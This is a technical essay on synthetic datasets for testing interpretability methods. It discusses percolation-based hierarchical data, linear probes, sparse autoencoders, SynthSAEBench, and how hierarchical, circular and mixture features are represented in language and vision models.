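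Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson prove that this holds in general and check it on small trees. The 500,000 trees they generated on six points were spread evenly over the 1,296 possible ones. Their algorithm's running time is almost proportional to the number of points. A more conventional method is to generate a random tree, shuffle its links and record the merges. By Pitman's theorem this gives the same distribution, so the dataset can be generated without the new algorithm.

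Brill's earlier code worked in the opposite direction, from coarse to fine. It repeatedly replaced a random point with two linked points and divided the old point's neighbours between them at random. The old point became a latent variable above the new ones. PIRAMID, the research division where Brill leads work on data models, says that the trees from this version approximate percolation clusters and that the new procedure is exact.

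### Positions and target values

The generator then gives each point a position in a 100-dimensional space. It places one point, puts each of its neighbours a random step away, and repeats this for their neighbours. Random steps in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between two points is roughly proportional to the number of links between them. Points that are close together usually have a recent common history in the tree.

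The target value comes from the hierarchy. Each latent variable receives a random value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This includes one latent variable for each single point, at the bottom of the hierarchy. If $d_x$ is the number of merges above point $x$, and $z_0, \dots, z_{d_x}$ are the values on the path from the top of the hierarchy to the point, the target is

$$y_x = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+d_x}}\sum_{i=0}^{d_x} z_i .$$

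In the four-point example, suppose the latent variable shared by all four points is 0.5, the one shared by A, B and D is −1.0, and the one shared by B and D is 1.2. The points' own values are 0.3 for A, −0.4 for B, 0.9 for C and 0.7 for D.

| Point | Sum of values | Divided by | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.3 = −0.2 | √3 | −0.12 |
| B | 0.5 − 1.0 + 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.3 | √4 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | √2 | 0.99 |
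| D | 0.5 − 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.4 | √4 | 0.70 |

A network receives only the positions and the targets. Other points carry no information about a point's own value, so that part of the target acts as noise.

### How lopsided the hierarchy is

On average, a point in a cluster of $s$ points goes through $\sqrt{\pi s/2}$ merges, which is about 560 for 200,000 points. If every merge joined two clusters of equal size, each point would go through only about 18.

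The hierarchy is so deep because most splits are very uneven. In a large random tree, about 37% of the points have only one link, so removing a random link has about a 37% chance of separating a single point from the rest. In a tree of 200,000 points, the chance that the smaller side contains at least a tenth of the points is about 0.5%. Near the top of the hierarchy, a latent variable and its larger child therefore usually cover almost the same points.

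People don't classify things this way. They wouldn't divide "animal" into one particular sparrow and every other animal. The percolation hierarchy does contain major divisions, but they are scattered among hundreds of trivial ones, and the number of merges above a latent variable is a poor indicator of its importance.

### Training a network

Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson generated two datasets. One is a single cluster of 200,000 points. For the other, they generated two million points in clusters of many sizes, then removed all clusters with fewer than 500 points. The formula for $n_s$ implies that the remaining clusters should contain only about 5 or 6% of the points, so the filter probably left a little over 100,000 points in about 80 clusters.

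They trained a network with three MLP blocks, similar to those in a transformer, to predict the target from the position. They compared it with ridge regression, which is a linear method, and with copying the target of the nearest other point. The scores are the share of variance explained ($R^2$) and the mean squared error:

| | One cluster: $R^2$ | One cluster: error | Many clusters: $R^2$ | Many clusters: error |
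|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.94 | 0.024 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Network | 0.94 | 0.026 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The task needs non-linear computation, since the linear method does much worse than the other two. But the network's accuracy does not show that it learned the hierarchy, because copying a neighbour's target works about as well. Copying works because two linked points share every latent variable above the merge that joined them. The network trained on 80% of the points, so about 91% of the test points were directly linked to at least one training point. A harder test would train on a small fraction of each cluster, so the network would have to infer the targets of points far from any training example.

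### Reading the latent variables with probes

To look for the hierarchy inside the network, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson trained a separate linear probe for every fifth depth in the hierarchy, from the top down to depth 200. At a given depth, each point has exactly one latent variable above it, and the probe was trained to predict that variable's value. They ignored latent variables that covered fewer than 150 points.

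Probes on the network's activations consistently had lower errors than probes on the raw positions. Within each block, probes on the wider hidden layer had lower errors than probes on the main activations. The importance of a latent variable was measured by the number of points it covers, divided by the square root of its cluster's size because the targets in a larger cluster are sums of more values. The activations' advantage over the raw positions was smaller for more important latent variables. The probes' error fell roughly as a power of importance but showed no such trend with depth.

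The errors also showed no clear progression across layers. They were very similar in all three blocks, both for single latent variables and for the running sum of values from the top of the hierarchy down. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson suggest that the network may not build the sum layer by layer.

The single-cluster result on size is weaker than it looks. In a cluster of 200,000 points, there is roughly a four in five chance that no split in the first 50 levels removes as much as a tenth of the remaining points. In that case, a single latent variable covers most of the cluster at depth 50, and all those points have the same value. A probe with a constant term can predict that value without using the activations. Such a probe would have a low error on the largest latent variables and a high error on the small ones, which is the pattern Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson report.

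A constant would not explain why probes on activations did better than probes on raw positions, because both kinds of probe can use one. It could explain why the advantage shrinks for large latent variables, though Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson suggest this happens because the positions already reveal the coarser groups. The dataset with many clusters is better evidence, because each cluster has its own values and a probe has to tell the clusters apart.

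Another weakness of the comparison with raw positions is that the activations have more dimensions. The positions have 100, while the main activations have 256 in the smaller network and 512 in the larger one, and the hidden layers have four times as many. A linear probe can fit more complicated functions of position when it has more non-linear combinations of the inputs, even random ones. An untrained network would supply such combinations, and it might also produce the same lack of progression across layers and the same advantage for the wider hidden layers.

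Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson do not report probes on an untrained network. Karvonen and colleagues included an untrained network in their chess and Othello tests, and it scored far below the trained ones. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the probes' advantage on the percolation data comes from training. The experiment shows that a linear probe recovers the latent variables better from the activations than from the inputs, but not that the network learned to represent them.

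Another control would use the fact that the positions do not determine the hierarchy. In an online comment on the model, Brill notes that many hierarchies are consistent with the same cluster, though Brill had not yet implemented a way to generate them. The chain A–D–B–C, for example, has five possible hierarchies, depending on the order in which its links appear. A researcher could train a network on the targets from one hierarchy, then probe it for the latent variables of both that hierarchy and another. If the probes did equally well on both, they would only be detecting where a point lies in the cluster, but if they did better on the hierarchy that produced the targets, training must have made the difference.

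Even if the control succeeded, the probe results would still be correlational. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson describe the experiments as a proof of concept and say that testing specific claims about the network will require interventions. The dataset is well suited to these because the effect of each latent variable on the target is known exactly. Raising $z_i$ by 1 raises the target by $1/\sqrt{1+d_x}$. A researcher could change the activations along a probe's direction to imitate a higher value of one latent variable, then check whether the network's predictions rise by the corresponding amount.

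### Testing sparse autoencoders on percolation data

Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson propose testing their data model by checking whether SAEs trained on their networks show feature splitting and absorption, as SAEs trained on language models do. They did not train any SAEs on these networks.

The hierarchy strongly favors SAEs that drop general features. A latent variable's two children split its points between them, with no overlap. If each child has its own SAE latent, another for the parent adds nothing, as with punctuation marks. This assumes that the network represents membership of a group as a direction. The probes instead tested the value attached to each group, which may not identify the group because many groups can have similar values.

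The number of latent variables is also a problem for SAEs. In the single cluster, about 560 groups contain any given point, which is more than the 256 dimensions of the network's main activations. An SAE that represented each group separately would not be sparse. Brill anticipated this in the random-lattice paper, suggesting that features of different clusters should rarely be active together, but that a network may use many levels of context features at once for a point within one cluster, which would make its representation dense.

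The dataset with many clusters is more promising. A point in a cluster of 3,000 has about 69 merges above it, fewer than the network's 512 dimensions. Even with this dataset, a researcher would have to decide which latent variables an SAE should recover. Many pairs of latent variables differ by a single point, and it would be unreasonable to penalize an SAE for merging them. The researcher could count only the latent variables whose two children are both large, but would then have to choose a minimum size, because percolation theory doesn't provide one.

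These questions matter because Principles of Intelligence's *Introducing PIRAMID* sets a goal of turning such datasets into a public benchmark within a year. The benchmark will need an agreed list of target features as well as a generator.

### What the dataset leaves out

Brill's scaling theory makes predictions for ideal learners on percolation clusters. Unlike Saxe and colleagues' theory of their linear network, it does not predict which features will form inside a network.

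The model also has no compositional hierarchy, since the 100 coordinates of a sample do not form parts and wholes. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson see the model as a complement to grammars.

The inputs are lists of numbers and the target is a single number, so the dataset cannot be used to train a language model. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson name tokens and classification tasks as possible extensions. They also list as a limitation the assumption that data fill the space at random.

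Each group also has exactly one parent, so the tree cannot represent overlapping groups such as "birds" and "animals that swim", which both include penguins although neither contains the other. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson suggest that percolation above the threshold, where clusters contain loops, might model overlapping concepts. But when there are loops, adding a link does not always merge two groups, so their construction of the hierarchy would not work without changes.

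## How to tell whether a synthetic dataset is realistic enough

SynthSAEBench and the percolation dataset both contain a taxonomic hierarchy, but the two hierarchies look very different. SynthSAEBench's trees end three levels below the root, whereas an average point in a large percolation cluster has hundreds of merges above it. They can't both be close to the hierarchy in a language model, and perhaps neither is. Researchers can compare a synthetic dataset with real models in four ways:

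| Test | What the researcher checks | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Methods go wrong on the synthetic data in the same ways as on real models | The data contain something that is enough to cause those failures |
| Statistics | Measurable quantities, such as firing rates, have similar values | The data are right about those quantities |
| Rankings | The methods that do best on the synthetic data also do best on real models | The data can help to choose between methods of the kind compared |
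| Settings | A conclusion holds when the designer's choices change | The conclusion does not depend on those choices, within the range tried |

### What the four tests can show

Designers most often rely on the failure test, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did with their five patterns, but different structures can produce the same failure. Feature splitting, for example, does not require a tree of classes. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points spread around a circle, with no classes. Larger SAEs lowered their loss by covering the circle with more latents, each firing on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew into the dozens.

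The failure test is more informative when the candidate structures would produce different results. Latents that cover a small curved surface should point in almost the same direction as their neighbours. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They found many more in the image classifier Inception-v1, although these could also be duplicates of one another.

A useful measurement for the statistics test comes from Michaud and colleagues, who ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the frequency fell as the rank to the power −0.74 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents, and −0.57 in one with about 32,000. The target rates in SynthSAEBench fall as the rank to the power −0.5, which is fairly close. However, the SynthSAEBench exponent describes true features, while the Gemma Scope exponents describe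 SAE latents, whose firing rates change with absorption and splitting. It would be fairer to train the same SAE design on Gemma's activations and on SynthSAEBench's, then compare the exponents for the latents.

The ranking test is closest to what an SAE designer wants to know, but it requires a trustworthy score on the real model. The evidence so far is mixed. Matryoshka SAEs score best on SynthSAEBench and on several language-model metrics, but not on the chess and Othello networks. Claude improved an SAE's performance on SynthSAEBench, but the improved SAE showed no clear benefit on language models. With only five designs, two unrelated rankings would agree on the best one a fifth of the time by chance.

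A measurement can be carried over in the same way as a ranking. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate superposition from an SAE trained on a network's activations. If $p_i$ is the share of total activation that belongs to SAE latent $i$, the number of effective features is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i},$$

and superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons. On toy networks, the estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the known answer. Bereska and colleagues then applied it to networks whose features are unknown, and it contradicted an earlier conclusion. Gorton and Lewis had found less superposition in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, but here such training increased the number of effective features when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare. Either the earlier conclusion does not hold for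 all networks, or the estimate becomes unreliable outside the toy networks on which the group could check it.

The settings test needs no real model, and the circle experiment fails it. On hollow spheres in several dimensions, SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. When Michaud and colleagues let the points' distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, extra latents stopped helping beyond about two per dimension. The rankings on SynthSAEBench mostly passed this kind of test, but the agreement between SCR and MCC did not.

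### Hierarchies in language models

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied how hierarchies appear in a language model's unembedding vectors, one for each token, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. They propose that the vector for a narrower concept is the vector for the broader one plus a perpendicular vector. Moving from "bird" to "fish" then changes the kind of animal without changing whether the word is an animal. They also propose that simple categories form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions. They tested this on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of is-a relations between English words.

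If language models represent "dog" as the "animal" direction plus a perpendicular dog direction, a testbed with independent features leaves out the link between "dog" and "animal". SynthSAEBench has roughly the right geometry, because its activations for a dog are the sum of an animal direction and a nearly perpendicular dog direction.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. A simplified calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose that all word vectors are random, perpendicular and of length 1, and that a concept's vector is the average over its words. The parent $p$ covers $n$ words, and the child $c$ covers $m$ of them. Then

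$$p \cdot p = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad c \cdot p = \frac{m}{mn} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (c-p)\cdot p = 0 .$$

The child's addition is exactly perpendicular to the parent, even though the vectors are random and the word lists could be nonsense. The result requires only that the parent's word list include all the child's words.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) repeated the check on Gemma, estimating each concept from a separate random sample of 70% of its words. Cosine similarities were near zero for true parents but not for wrong ones. However, random vectors would show a similar contrast. In the simplified setting, a child with a fifth of its parent's words has an expected similarity of about −0.14 with its true parent and −0.41 with an unrelated parent of the same size.

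Their main result is harder to explain away. They found that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, and that this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps $d$ between them. They measured it as

$$\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d},$$

where $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur together. An older method, word2vec, learns word vectors from such statistics alone, so Nava and Wyart could derive the geometry. Take "organism", its children "plant" and "animal", and their children "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". With the fitted curve, the strongest pattern includes all seven words (eigenvalue 3.47), the next separates plants from animals (2.71), and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish (1.80 each). This is the same order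 as in Saxe and colleagues' theory. Gemma's unembedding vectors matched these predictions much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words, a control that random vectors would not pass.

The coarse-to-fine arrangement therefore has at least two possible explanations. A model could build it by adding a direction for each level of a tree, as in SynthSAEBench, or the arrangement could follow from pairwise word statistics without any separate "animal" feature. A missing "animal" latent is an SAE error under the first explanation but not necessarily under the second.

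A synthetic dataset's co-occurrence rates can also be checked against the fitted curve, which implies that a parent and child appear together about 1.8 times as often as chance would predict, siblings 1.2 times and cousins 1.01 times. In SynthSAEBench, a child never appears without its parent, and siblings in a tree never appear together. The comparison is imperfect because the curve concerns words in a stretch of text, while SynthSAEBench concerns features active at once. Still, strictly exclusive siblings are a questionable assumption. No token is both a dog and a bird, but a sentence can mention both, and a language model's activations carry information from earlier tokens.

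All of this evidence comes from the unembedding vectors, but researchers usually train SAEs on activations from earlier layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes both this limitation and that Park and colleagues' method only handles concepts that fit in one token. It extends the analysis to intermediate layers and to multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth", which falls under "baseball player". According to Nava and Wyart's summary, a linear transformation of the hidden activations can predict a broader concept's representation from that of a narrower one.

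### Circles and other manifolds

Some features can't be represented by a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are independent or never active together. Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group, and the months did in another.

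The group then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. At least in the early layers, moving the activations to another day's position on the circle and setting everything else to its average changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. Prieto and colleagues' network formed a circle of months just from copying word counts, so a circle alone does not show that a network uses it for arithmetic.

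A tree would represent the weekdays as seven mutually exclusive children of "weekday" in roughly perpendicular directions, so Monday would be no more similar to Tuesday than to Friday. On an evenly spaced circle, the cosine similarity is 0.62 between Monday and Tuesday and −0.90 between Monday and Friday. Independent features would be even less realistic, because a token could be Monday and Tuesday at once. There is also no natural way to score a circle with the MCC, because it pairs each SAE latent with one direction.

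It is hard to say how much realism a testbed loses by leaving out circular features. In GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000, and Engels and colleagues found few others they could interpret. They do not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

Even a single common feature of this kind could matter. Michaud and colleagues adapted Brill's theory of neural scaling to ask how an SAE should divide $N$ latents among features. If feature $i$ appears with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the SAE minimises

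$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$. A feature with a single direction and a fixed strength needs only one latent, so an SAE learns the $N$ most common features. If $p_i$ falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the total loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

Now suppose every feature is a manifold on which more latents always help, with a loss of $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the total loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$, and the number of features that receive any latents grows only as

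$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found three million features. The improvement curve follows a power law whether an SAE is learning new features or dividing up old ones, so the curve alone cannot distinguish the two.

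Whether this happens in language models depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and Michaud and colleagues say they know neither. They read the Gemma Scope slopes as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, well above the $\beta$ of 0.05 they measured on hollow spheres. But they define the slope as $-(1+\alpha)$, which would put $\alpha$ between −0.43 and −0.26. Their derivation assumes a positive $\alpha$. With a negative one, the same rule for dividing latents would spread them over many features instead of concentrating them on the common ones. The effect of varying the radius is also evidence against the problem, because the weekday circle in GPT-2 varies in radius too, and Engels and colleagues describe the overall shape as closer to a cone. The case that SAEs waste most of their latents on manifolds is therefore weak for now, but tests using only linear features could not have revealed the possibility.

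### Mixtures in vision models

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) departs further from single directions. It studies DINO, a family of vision models, and proposes that each image token is a mixture of a few typical examples from different groups, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. Within each group, the weights are at least zero and add up to 1, so the possible mixtures of three animals fill a triangle with the pure animals at its corners. Adding every point in the animal triangle to every point in the colour triangle gives a larger shape, called the Minkowski sum of the two, and a concept is a region of this shape.

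The proposal has a basis in how transformers work. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that add up to 1, and the model sums the outputs of its heads. The paper also reports signs of this geometry in the activations, but presents it as a direction to explore. Park and colleagues use a related idea when they construct polytopes from direct sums of simplices.

In a mixture, more "rabbit" means less of every other animal. Independent features lack this trade-off. A tree with exclusive siblings has it only in its most extreme form, where one sibling is fully present and the others are absent, so it cannot represent an image halfway between two animals.

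Mixtures would also make it harder to define the correct answer. Adding any fixed vector to all the animal corners and subtracting it from all the colour corners leaves every sum unchanged, so activations alone don't determine the corners. If two triangles lie in separate planes, their sum has nine corners, one for each animal-colour pair, such as "brown rabbit". An SAE designed to find extreme points could return these nine combinations instead of the six original concepts, much as the sparsity penalty favours "red triangle" over "red" and "triangle".

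### Modelling the activations or the data

A designer can add circles or mixtures directly to artificial activations or try to generate data from which a network will form them. SynthSAEBench and Michaud and colleagues' spheres use artificial activations. This approach gives exact feature directions and lets the designer change one property at a time, which revealed the effect of the radius. But the designer can include only shapes that someone has already found or guessed.

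Nava and Wyart's result is a good argument for modelling the data instead. If word statistics are enough to produce the hierarchical geometry, a designer who gets the statistics right doesn't have to specify the geometry. Researchers can also count words in text, but not the features of a language model. The argument is strongest for word2vec, where the theory applies directly. For Gemma it rests on a resemblance, and the tests excluded words with several meanings.

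PIRAMID describes several planned tests of how realistic its percolation dataset is. One is to pretrain a network on synthetic data and measure whether this helps it learn natural data. If percolation data helped more than other synthetic data, it would probably share some structure with natural data, though the test wouldn't show which structure. Another test is to compare the spectrum of the percolation data with the power-law spectra of natural data.

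The scale-aware interpretability agenda gives hierarchical data a larger role. Greenspan and colleagues base their approach on renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system at coarser and coarser scales, keeping the details that affect large-scale behaviour and averaging out the rest. They want interpretability tools to do the same with features and to guarantee that, given the coarse description, no change to the discarded features can alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. An SAE provides no such guarantee, and feature splitting in a larger SAE does not show which level of detail the model uses for a given task.

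One proposal is to begin with a "toy model of renormalisation" to study scale, much as Elhage and colleagues used a toy model to study sparsity. This would probably mean training networks on data with a known hierarchy and checking whether the coarse features a tool finds respect that hierarchy. Its proponents acknowledge that the right notion of scale for a neural network is unknown, that the physics may apply only in special cases, and that a feature can look negligible at one scale and still affect large-scale behaviour.

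Percolation data, which comes from some of the same researchers, would be a demanding first test. Each latent variable above a point contributes equally to the variance of its target. For a point with 69 merges above it, the target is a sum of 70 values, and ignoring the ten finest removes a seventh of the variance. These details matter, so a sound tool should report a large bound. Giving the finer latent variables smaller values would test whether a tool can also identify details that are safe to ignore.

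The main argument against richer testbeds is that each new structure brings settings that nobody can measure. To add manifolds to SynthSAEBench, a designer would have to choose how many features are manifolds, their dimensions and shapes, how often they appear and how much their radius varies. Changing the radius alone was enough to reverse Michaud and colleagues' result. Two options for each of these five choices would already produce 32 datasets, and a method might do well on some and badly on others. Data models have the same problem. Percolation theory fixes the cluster sizes, but Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson still had to choose the target formula, the number of dimensions, the smallest cluster and the network.

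But leaving out a structure is also a choice of setting. A testbed without circles sets their number to zero, which is wrong for at least GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. When researchers can't measure a setting, they can run the experiment at both ends of its plausible range. If the conclusion stays the same, the exact value matters less. If it changes, as it did with the radius, they have found something specific to measure in real models.
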